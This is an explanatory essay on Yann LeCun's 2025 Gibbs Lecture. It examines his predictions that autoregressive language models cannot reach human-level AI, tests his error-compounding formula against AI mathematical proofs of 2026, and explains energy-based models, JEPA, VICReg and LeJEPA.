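# Yann LeCun's 2025 Gibbs Lecture, "Mathematical Obstacles on the Way to Human-Level AI"

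## The lecture and what it predicted

On 9 January 2025, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a public lecture in Seattle titled "Mathematical Obstacles on the Way to Human-Level AI". He argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not lead to machines with human abilities. He proposed a different design, and conceded that it raises mathematical problems nobody yet knows how to solve.

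LeCun gave the 2025 Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture of the American Mathematical Society (AMS). The society's council founded the lectureship in 1923, in memory of the mathematical physicist Gibbs, to give the public some idea of mathematics and its uses. *AMS Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectures* lists Albert Einstein, John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel and Claude Shannon among the speakers. Earlier lectures had also dealt with thinking machines. Herbert Simon spoke in 1984 on computer models of scientific and mathematical discovery, and Richard Baraniuk spoke in 2023 on the mathematics of deep learning.

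LeCun spoke on the second evening of the Joint Mathematics Meetings, held from 8 to 11 January and attended by 5,444 mathematicians (Siobhan Roberts, *In Seattle, a Convergence of 5,444 Mathematical Minds*, The New York Times, 2025). Bryna Kra, the president of the AMS, had set "Mathematics in the Age of A.I." as the official theme. She meant it as a "wake-up call" to colleagues about their teaching, students and research.

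LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, according to a published dialogue between Manyika and LeCun. He became a professor at New York University (NYU) in 2003 and joined Facebook (now Meta) ten years later as the founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR. When he gave the lecture in January 2025, Meta was a large producer of language models, the Llama series. He has since left Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company he founded, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field at Brown* (2026). He therefore now has a commercial stake in the alternative he recommended in Seattle.

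LeCun drew much laughter when he said that the state of machine learning is "that it sucks," and presumably again when he explained that researchers cannot yet reproduce what a cat can do, let alone a mathematician. Deirdre Haskell, a logician who directs the Fields Institute in Toronto, told The New York Times that she appreciated the reminder that today's AI is only one possible kind of artificial intelligence. Her comment did not endorse his forecast, and at the time she was planning a collection of computer-checked results for AI systems to use in mathematical research. Online, one viewer explained the whole argument in plain language for readers without the mathematics, and disagreed with it.

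### How a language model learns and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The train leaves at", it might give "noon" a probability of 0.2 and "giraffe" close to zero.

In training, engineers run the model over a vast body of text, compare each prediction with the token that really came next, and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the real token gets a higher probability next time. In symbols, they minimise the sum of

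−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over all positions t in the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.2, the penalty at that position is about 1.6 (with natural logarithms); at 0.8 it drops to about 0.2. The wiring of the network lets each prediction draw only on earlier tokens, since a model that could see the answer would learn nothing. As for scale, LeCun put typical models at 1 billion to 500 billion parameters in March 2024, and the training text at 30 trillion tokens in September 2025.

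The model uses the same machinery to write. It reads the user's prompt, computes the probabilities for the next token and draws one. The program appends that token to the input and runs the model again. Models that take their own output as input are called autoregressive. Two features of this loop matter for LeCun's case. The basic procedure cannot remove a token once it is part of the input, and it uses the same number of computational steps for each token, however hard the question is.

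Next-token training is one form of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest. Another form blanks out words in the middle of a sentence and trains the network to restore them. Self-supervised learning needs no human labels because the data contain the answers. In supervised learning, people must supply the answers, such as the name of the animal in each photograph. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions to earn rewards, often an enormous number of times.

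LeCun objects to what the model has to predict, not to self-supervised learning itself. In his Harvard slides, he credits self-supervised learning with having "taken over the world".

### Human-level AI and "advanced machine intelligence"

LeCun dislikes the usual term for the goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). He told the Seattle audience that people "do not have general intelligence at all" and are extremely specialised. He prefers "human-level AI" for a machine with a person's range of abilities, and "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) for the programme that should lead there. AMI is pronounced as a word, like "ami", the French for "friend".

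A month later in Paris, LeCun listed what such a machine needs (transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). It should learn models of the world from sensory input, have persistent memory, plan its actions towards an objective, and reason. It should also be controllable and safe by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning (further training after the main run) for this.

LeCun lists these ingredients of human-level AI but has never set a score or test that would settle whether a machine has reached it. Instead, he offers everyday comparisons, such as a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table without special training and a seventeen-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. These examples reflect Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for AI, and the reverse.

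### Earlier talks and the written record

LeCun had used versions of the title since at least 2016, when he gave a talk called *Obstacles to AI, Mathematical and Otherwise* at a workshop on harmonic analysis and machine learning at the Banff research station in Canada. The abstract of his 2018 public lecture, *AI Breakthroughs & Obstacles to Progress, Mathematical and Otherwise*, already contains the positive half of the argument he made in Seattle, which is that animals learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that a machine that could predict the world could plan.

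In 2018, LeCun complained instead that nearly all the successes of deep learning relied on labels supplied by people, and that reinforcement learning needed too many trials. Self-supervised training on text has since resolved much of the first complaint, through the language models he now criticises. His interest in world models is thus older than his case against language models and does not depend on it, so one could reject everything he says about chatbots and still find the research programme worthwhile.

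LeCun worked out the programme in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which describes a machine with separate modules for perception, memory, prediction, cost and action. By October 2024, when he lectured at Columbia University, language models had become the standard example of a system that falls short. The abstract of that talk, reproduced in TH Köln's *How Could Machines Reach Human-Level Intelligence?*, lists common sense, persistent memory, reasoning and planning among the abilities that language models still lack.

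The Seattle lecture is available as a video, linked from the Courant Institute's *Josiah W. Gibbs Lecture*, and is quoted in the Times. For formulas and figures, the best written record is a pair of slide decks from closely related talks: LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), from a lecture at Harvard on 28 March 2024, and his *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), from a seminar at NYU on 10 September 2025. Most of the argument is the same in both, often word for word. Some numbers and caveats changed between the two, however, so a figure from either deck is evidence of what LeCun was arguing in those years but may differ from what he showed in Seattle.

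### Four predictions

LeCun did not number his claims. Taken apart, they come to four:

1. Autoregressive language models will not reach human-level AI.
2. Their errors compound, so that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length, and nobody can fix this without a major redesign.
3. Human-level AI requires learning from sensory data such as video, and generative models fail on such data. (By "generative" LeCun means models that predict the data itself in full detail, down to the pixels of the next frame.)
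4. The better route is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of what is missing or still to come, together with inference by optimization, in which the machine searches for the answer or plan that best meets an objective.

LeCun has made the first prediction in a strong and a weak form. In the Harvard deck he wrote that these models "can not approach human-level intelligence", and also that scaling them up will not take us there. In a May 2025 interview that Language Log quotes, he denied only that "just scaling up" would do it. If a language model with a new kind of training, or with a search procedure wrapped around it, reached human level, the strong version would be false but the weak one could still be true. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he explained that language models are useful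 tools and a "dead end" only as a way to human-level AI.

Prediction 2 is also hard to test, because LeCun gives no criterion for a "major redesign". A defender could count any fix that works as one and never concede that the prediction failed. Testing it requires deciding in advance which changes still leave a model autoregressive.

The third prediction combines two claims, and the first could be true without the second. Sensory data might be indispensable even if generative models can learn from it perfectly well. LeCun is categorical about the second claim. In the NYU deck, he answers "NO!!!" to the question of whether one can train a generative architecture on continuous data. This makes it the claim most open to refutation among the four predictions. The fourth prediction is comparative and does not follow from the others, since language models and JEPA could both stall.

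The first prediction can also be checked against the Harvard deck, where LeCun listed "reasoning, planning, math" and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators among the things autoregressive models are not good for. Eighteen months later, in the NYU deck, he mentioned AI systems that do mathematics and prove theorems, and asked where his domestic robot was. In *World Models* (2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, he asked why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clean the house. So by his own account, part of the 2024 list no longer held, and he had stopped grouping mathematics with housework among AI's weaknesses. The dinner table and the driving lessons were already in the Harvard deck, so he did not invent the household tests afterwards to save the argument.

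### The advice to researchers

LeCun's best-known sentence on the subject is advice rather than a forecast: "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs" (large language models). It was not yet among his recommendations at Harvard in March 2024. On the corresponding slide there, he told researchers to abandon generative models, probabilistic models, contrastive methods (a family of training techniques) and, for most purposes, reinforcement learning. He gave the advice about LLMs near the end of the Paris talk in February 2025. It appears in capitals in the NYU deck, and The Brown Daily Herald reported that it appeared in red at Brown in April 2026. The Times report from Seattle does not mention it.

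LeCun gives this advice partly because language models are in the hands of large companies. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him telling young developers at a conference that they have nothing to contribute there. A doctoral student could accept that and still expect the companies to succeed. The advice can therefore be sound even if prediction 1 is wrong, and how popular it is among students is not evidence for or against the prediction.

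### Dates

Neither deck gives a deadline for any of the four predictions. In the Harvard slides, LeCun wrote that human-level AI will take "years to decades", a range that rules out very little.

He was bolder two weeks after Seattle, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. These statements were made outside the lecture, but they are the nearest thing to a timetable for it. The transcript in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* contains three that somebody can check:

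- Human-level AI will not arrive within two years.
- The "shelf life" of the language-model paradigm is probably three to five years, and within five years nobody in their right mind will use such models as the central component of an AI system.
- A new paradigm, with some common sense and an ability to learn by observing the world, will emerge in three to five years, if the plan of his group at Meta succeeds on schedule.

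The second statement goes well beyond the four predictions because it forecasts what engineers will choose to build with. A technology can fall short of human level and still stay in use for decades. The forecast should be easy to check in January 2030, by looking at whether the leading systems have a language model at their centre. The third statement is weaker than it looks, because it has a condition attached and because LeCun has since left the group whose plan it was. The two-year claim can be checked first, in January 2027.

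## The argument against predicting one token at a time

LeCun's argument for his second prediction, that errors compound as an answer gets longer, fits on one slide. In both slide decks, he concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed".

### The formula and its premises

LeCun pictures all possible token sequences as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. The argument then needs three premises:

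1. Each new token has some probability e of taking the text out of the smaller tree.
2. That probability is the same at every position, and errors are independent of one another.
3. A text that has left the smaller tree never gets back in.

An answer of n tokens is correct only if every token stays inside. Each does so with probability 1 − e, so

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, or one fatal error per thousand tokens on average, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about 37% of the time and one of 5,000 tokens about 0.7% of the time. LeCun gave the formula without conditions in the Harvard deck, but had added "assuming independence of errors" by the time of the NYU deck. Both slides end with the claim that the problem is not fixable "without a major redesign".

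The independence caveat matters less than it looks. Let eₜ be the chance that token t spoils a text that was correct up to that point. Probability theory then gives, with no assumption of independence,

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

This product shrinks towards zero only if the sum of the eₜ grows without limit as the text gets longer. If they add up to 0.05 over the whole text, however long it is, the answer is correct about 95% of the time. So the argument depends mainly on e staying constant.

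The risk of error per token, e, varies in ordinary text. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are almost determined by the text before them, while a few, such as a digit in a sum or the choice of method in a proof, carry most of the risk. If only 50 tokens in 5,000 carry a risk of 0.001 and the others carry none, the chance of success is again about 95%. LeCun gives no measured value of e in either slide deck.

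Confusing e with the training penalty can also lead to overestimating it. Only a token that rules out every correct answer counts towards e. A model that gives the next word of a real text a probability of 0.2 does not make an error 80% of the time, because most questions have many correct answers, which can be worded in many ways.

The third premise is the weakest. A language model cannot delete a token, but it can write "that is wrong" and do the sum again. If the reader judges only the final answer, a text with a corrected mistake in the middle never left the set of correct answers. Suppose the model repairs a fraction r of its errors. Then e(1 − r) takes the place of e in the formula, with these results for e = 0.001:

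| Length in tokens | No repair | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 50,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

LeCun could fairly reply that the last row supports him, since repairing errors at a fixed rate delays the decline without preventing it. But a delay may be enough for a useful system. By the formula, the success rate falls to one half at a length of about 0.69/e, so cutting the unrepaired error rate to a tenth multiplies that length by ten.

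### Evidence from long tasks

On the same slide, LeCun cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on problems made of many small steps, such as long multiplication and logic puzzles. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that, under certain assumptions, errors on such tasks compound exponentially. The paper was good evidence about the models of 2023, which had little or no training in working through a problem at length before answering.

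In a later paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the preceding text, which is worse than if errors were independent. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. So models can fail to repair their errors, and training can make them better at it, which fits neither premise 3 nor the assumption of a fixed repair rate.

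The philosopher Toby Ord came closest to rescuing the formula, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that measures what such agents can do, and found that a constant risk of failure per minute of the task fitted them well. (The minutes are those a skilled person would need.) Success then halves with each further stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive substance decays:

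P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Under this model, success falls with task length along the same curve as in LeCun's argument, but length is measured in minutes instead of tokens. For the agent to succeed 80% of the time, tasks can be only about a third as long as T, and for 99%, only about one seventieth as long.

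T, which METR calls the time horizon, has risen. METR put it at about an hour for the best model in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. The later figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so the two figures don't establish a 27-fold gain. If Ord's curve still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% success rate on tasks of nearly nine hours and 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes. Success may well decay exponentially with length, as LeCun argued, but developers have kept lowering the rate of decay. This counts against his claim that the problem is "not fixable", unless the changes that lowered the rate amount to a redesign.

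### The same computation for every token

LeCun's other objection to the token-by-token loop is that the model produces each token with a fixed number of layers, and so a fixed number of computational steps. In the Harvard deck, he inferred "weak representational power" from this. In July 2025, according to the transcript that Digital Watch published, he gave the example of a question that asks for a yes or no. He said the model has the same amount of computation available for an easy question as for a hard one, whereas a person would think longer about the hard one.

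LeCun is right that a model answering at once uses as much computation on an easy yes-or-no question as on a hard one. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion operations to produce the word "yes", whether the question is about the colour of grass or the truth of a conjecture.

The usual remedy is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In Seattle LeCun dismissed this as a trick and implied that it does not really solve the problem. But after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a model has used 10,000 times as much computation on a one-word answer as it would have by answering immediately, and each step could use the results of earlier steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied the theoretical benefit in *The Expressive Power of Transformers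 with Chain of Thought* (2023). Given standard conjectures in complexity theory, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, cannot solve some simple step-by-step problems if they must answer immediately. With enough intermediate steps, they can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of solving a problem efficiently. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

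Developers have since trained models to use longer chains of thought. In reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, a model receives a reward when its chain of thought reaches the correct answer, and it learns to write more tokens for harder problems. The computation per token stays fixed, so the total computation grows with the difficulty.

LeCun's better objection to chain of thought, beyond calling it a "trick", is that people do most of their thinking in their heads. They manipulate a mental model of the situation and imagine what might happen, he said in July 2025. You don't have to write this down "unless you do mathematics, which is a special case, or perhaps coding". On this view, chain of thought will work on problems where writing helps people think, and disappoint on others. But the exception is large, because it covers the two fields where language models have since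 done best. In March 2024, LeCun had listed one of them, mathematics, among the things language models are not good for.

### Mathematics in 2026

Proofs are a hard test for a system whose errors compound, because one false step can ruin hundreds of pages. In the spring of 2026, AI systems began to pass this test on problems that people had failed to solve for decades. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than fifty years. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as a large language model and reports that its prompt had to include an instruction not to give up.

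On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that, for a whole family of optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the conjecture for years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she found the paper almost unreadable and its central construction bizarre and "completely new". Her reaction makes it hard to explain the proof as a combination of known arguments.

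Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens. Under LeCun's argument, with e = 0.001 and no repair, the chance of getting through a million tokens without a fatal error would be less than 10^-400. The model made at least some progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. If every attempt had run to a million tokens, that success rate would correspond to about 2.4 fatal errors per million tokens. The true rate is probably lower, because the model may have failed on many of the other problems for lack of an idea rather than because of an error.

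It also failed on more than 90% of the problems, and some of its proofs contained errors. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. Results with a certificate seem to be more reliable. Six weeks later, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a certificate had yet had to be retracted, though several without one had.

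The title of that post is a joke about a dismissive nickname for language models, and the post was prompted by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a certain function and implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which he had found with the company's model Claude and which runs to 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed that it proves the right statement and run the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

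In March 2024, LeCun demonstrated Meta's image generator by asking it for a picture of a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. He was not alone in thinking that an actual proof of this kind was far off. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Alpöge's part in the proof was large. Claude had worked on the hypothesis earlier in the year without solving it, though Anthropic published a lesser result from the attempt. In the November proof, Alpöge chose the line of attack. In a note that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote "I guided us to the right situation" but added that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Levent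 Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. The October results are therefore stronger evidence that a model can work through a long problem unaided, even though the Riemann hypothesis is the more important problem. The Riemann proof is better evidence on compounding errors, because no fatal error survives in its 17 million lines, whoever had the ideas.

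### Whether this is still a language model

LeCun allowed for a "major redesign", so his second prediction still holds if these systems count as one. Two changes since 2023 matter most. In 2023, developers used reinforcement learning mainly to make models give answers that people preferred. They now also use it on a large scale to train models on problems with checkable answers. The models also rely much more on tools, including proof checkers such as Lean. When a model writes a faulty step, the checker rejects it, the system adds the error message to the model's input, and the model tries again.

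With both changes, the model still predicts one token at a time. Reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters, and a tool's output enters the input as more tokens. In that sense these systems are still autoregressive, and, at least for mathematics and code, LeCun was wrong to say that nobody could fix compounding errors in such a model.

LeCun's defenders can answer that the token-by-token loop is now only a component of a larger system. A system that proposes a step, has a program test it and tries again is searching for an output that meets an objective, which resembles the inference by optimization he recommends. He anticipated this defence in July 2025. Asked whether language models would never reach human intelligence, he replied that "something will get there", but that "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". On that reading, the proofs of 2026 support him. This defence remains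 possible for the Unique Games proof, because OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results only to an "internal frontier model", so outsiders cannot rule out a change of architecture.

The first reading is still the better one, mainly because LeCun's own usage supports it. In his April 2026 Brown slides, where he acknowledged AI's successes in code and mathematics, he classed agents built on language models as "System 1", the psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking. He wrote that they have no reasoning and no way to imagine the effects of their actions. Since he still called the current systems language models when he listed their failings, he cannot count them as a redesign when they prove theorems.

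LeCun's concession on mathematics did not soften his first prediction. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". The two positions are compatible because mathematics and code make it unusually easy for a system to find and repair its own mistakes. Lean can check every step of a proof, and tests can check a program, but most of what people do has no comparable check. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

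The Brown slides do not include the formula (1 − e)ⁿ. They describe LeCun's alternative, in which a world model predicts the result of one action, then uses that prediction as input to predict the result of the next. He says the model is "applied auto-regressively in representation space". Errors can compound in this process too, so his design needs its own way to correct them.

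## Learning from sensory data with energy-based models and JEPA

LeCun supports the first half of his third prediction, that human-level AI requires learning from sensory data, with a piece of arithmetic.

### How much a child sees

In the NYU deck, LeCun estimates that a child's eyes deliver slightly more data in its first four years than a large language model's training text contains. He counts 2 million fibres in the optic nerves and assumes that each carries about 1 byte per second. The child is awake for about 16,000 hours in that time, or 57.6 million seconds, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The training text is 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, and would take a person 450,000 years to read.

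Eighteen months earlier, in the Harvard deck, LeCun assumed 10 bytes per second per fibre and 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data. The text figure grew by a factor of 4.5 between the two decks, but most of the drop in the ratio came from cutting the byte rate to a tenth. With the old rate and the new text figure, the child would still have seen about 13 times more data. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the byte rate per fibre, for which neither slide gives a source.

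The number of raw bytes is also a poor measure of how much a learner can learn. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, while a sentence such as "glass breaks when you drop it" summarizes many observations in about 30 bytes. Self-supervised learning does need repetition, because a model can only predict data whose parts depend on one another, but then the number of bytes isn't what matters. Children born blind get nothing through the optic nerve and still grow up with human abilities, which is evidence against measuring sensory experience by the optic nerve's capacity. Some sensory experience may still be necessary, since these children hear, touch and move.

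LeCun was still arguing in November 2026 that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). His case for JEPA also depends on the prediction that generative models fail on video.

### Why video is harder to predict than text

Suppose a pen balanced on its tip is equally likely to fall left or right. A model trained to predict the next video frame with the smallest squared error will predict the average of the two outcomes, a faint pen on both sides, which never happens. A language model avoids this by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. LeCun says this approach doesn't work for video, and he describes the difficulty in terms of energy.

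An energy function F(x, y) gives a low number when y is a plausible continuation of x and a higher one when it is not. Both falls of the pen can have low energy. The Gibbs-Boltzmann distribution, borrowed from physics, turns energies into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / ∫ exp(−βF(x, y′)) dy′

Here β is a positive constant. The integral in the denominator runs over every possible y′. For a language model, it is a sum over perhaps 100,000 tokens, which a computer can add up. But a small colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and nobody can compute the integral over a space with that many dimensions for a general F. LeCun advises giving up probabilities and keeping the energy, since comparing two candidate futures doesn't require the denominator.

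But a generative model doesn't have to compute the integral either. The denominator does not depend on y, so it drops out of the gradient:

∇ log p(y | x) = −β ∇F(x, y), with the gradient taken with respect to y

Diffusion models, which underlie most current video generators, learn the gradient of the log-probability, which doesn't require computing the probability itself. Engineers add noise to real videos and train a network to remove it. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Different starting noise leads to different futures, so the model doesn't have to average them. LeCun lists score matching, a way of learning this gradient, among the methods for training energy-based models. His argument from intractability holds for models that must compute explicit probabilities, but not for all generative models. His objection that a generative model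 must predict every irrelevant detail still applies to diffusion.

### JEPA and collapse

A JEPA avoids predicting every detail of the target y by predicting a representation of it. One encoder turns the observed input x into a representation sₓ, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor estimates s_y from sₓ, possibly with an action a and a latent variable z that represents information about y that x doesn't provide. The energy is the distance between the estimate and s_y. If the leaves of a tree move unpredictably in the wind, the encoder can omit them from the representation. LeCun compares this with physics, which makes predictions from a few relevant variables. For example, computing a planet's orbit requires its position and velocity but not its weather.

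Letting the encoders discard detail creates a problem called collapse. If both encoders output zeros for every input, the prediction is always perfect and the energy is low everywhere, so the model has learned nothing. A model that predicts pixels directly cannot collapse in this way because its target is fixed.

Contrastive training prevents collapse by lowering the energy of real pairs and raising the energy of mismatched ones. In a space with many dimensions, the energy could wrongly be low in too many directions, so the method needs enormous numbers of mismatched examples. LeCun puts its practical limit at representations of around 200 dimensions. Regularized training instead adds a penalty that limits how much of the space can have low energy.

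The best-known JEPAs for images and video, I-JEPA and V-JEPA, used distillation rather than either of these methods. In distillation, one network learns to match a slowly updated copy of itself. LeCun concedes on his slides that "we don't completely understand why it works!"

### VICReg term by term

LeCun presents VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization), which he developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce, in more detail than any other regularized method. The network receives n pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of the same photograph, and turns them into two batches of vectors, Z = (z₁, …, zₙ) and Z′ = (z′₁, …, z′ₙ), where each vector has d components.

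The invariance term is the prediction error, which pulls the two vectors of each pair together:

s(Z, Z′) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖²

The variance term penalises any component whose standard deviation over the batch falls below 1:

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + ε))

Here zʲ is the j-th component and ε is a small constant that keeps the derivative finite. This term rules out the all-zeros solution. The network could still satisfy it by writing the same number into all d components, so the covariance term penalises every pair of components that vary together:

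c(Z) = (1/d) Σ C²ⱼₖ, summed over all j ≠ k

where C is the covariance matrix of the batch. The full loss is

L = λ s(Z, Z′) + μ [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

with weights λ, μ and ν that the engineer chooses. In the version in the Harvard deck, an extra network first expands a representation of 2,048 components to 8,192, and the loss applies to the expanded vectors.

### The missing lower bound

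The variance and covariance terms are meant to maximize the information in the representation. LeCun points out in the NYU deck that they cannot guarantee this because there are only upper bounds on information content: "We do not have lower bounds on information content !!!"

A two-component example shows the gap. Let u be a standard normal variable and let

v = (u² − 1)/√2

Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is E[uv] = (E[u³] − E[u])/√2 = 0, because the odd moments of a normal variable with mean 0 are zero. They therefore satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance terms, even though u fully determines v and the second component adds no information.

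The problem can be stated precisely using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A vector of d components with covariance matrix C has an entropy of at most ½ log((2πe)ᵈ det C), and only a Gaussian reaches this upper bound. For u and v the bound is 2.84 nats, but the actual entropy is minus infinity because all the points lie on a parabola, which has no area. Training with VICReg raises the bound, but dependencies that the covariance doesn't capture can leave the actual entropy far below it.

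### LeJEPA and its theorems

Ten months after the Seattle lecture, *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) proposed constraining the whole distribution of the representations instead of only its variances and covariances. The target is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

They justify the isotropic Gaussian with a theorem about how well representations serve later tasks. The theorem assumes that nobody knows what those tasks will be and that the representations' total variance is fixed. If a linear model makes the predictions, its estimates are less stable when the variance is spread unevenly across directions. For two nonlinear methods, which predict from nearby examples, the isotropic Gaussian is the only distribution that minimises the average squared bias, to leading order and under some smoothness conditions. Complete ignorance of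 the tasks is a strong assumption, since a robot needs to know more about the obstacle in front of it than about the wallpaper. LeCun lists steering self-supervised learning towards "interesting or useful features" among his open problems.

The regularizer, SIGReg, rests on a classical result: two distributions are equal if they look the same when projected onto every line. At each training step, the program draws random directions a (256 by default), projects all N vectors in the batch onto each, and computes

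N ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, with φ(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i t a·zₙ)

Here φ is the characteristic function of the projected data, exp(−t²/2) is that of a standard normal variable, and w is a weight. The penalty is the average over all directions. SIGReg penalizes the example above because v never falls below −0.71, whereas a standard normal variable does 24% of the time. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that matching any finite number of moments, as VICReg does with two, is not enough.

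If the match were perfect, the entropy would equal its upper bound, closing the gap LeCun complained about. In practice, the match can be inexact because the batch and the set of directions are finite.

Training with LeJEPA was stable across more than 60 network designs, without the tricks that distillation needs. A linear classifier on top of its frozen representations reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test. LeCun reported 86.5% in 2024 for DINOv2, a distillation model trained on far more images, so LeJEPA's gains so far are in simplicity and reliability more than in accuracy.

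Gaussian representations can still be scrambled. If one rotates every point of a round Gaussian cloud by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the result is a spiral, but the cloud as a whole remains Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, worked out when training undoes such scrambling. They assume that the world consists of independent Gaussian quantities z, and that two related observations come from states linked by

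z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. An unknown process turns these states into images. Their theorem is that a network which minimises LeJEPA's loss exactly must recover z, up to a rotation or reflection. The reason is that nonlinear features are harder to predict. With ρ = 0.9, u has a correlation of 0.9 between the two observations, but v has only 0.9² = 0.81. A network with two components therefore does better to store a second real quantity than to store v.

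This reasoning depends on all quantities changing at the same rate. If the second real quantity had a correlation of only 0.7, VICReg's terms would favour the redundant v. SIGReg would reject v because it is not Gaussian, but the theorem does not cover unequal rates. Klindt and colleagues tested such a case with images of a two-jointed arm. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, the network recovered up to 95% of the variance. When a trained controller produced the movements, the angles were not Gaussian and the joints moved at different rates, and the network never recovered more than half. Most real video probably resembles the second case. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that within a somewhat wider class of worlds the guarantee holds only for Gaussian quantities.

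### What remains unproved

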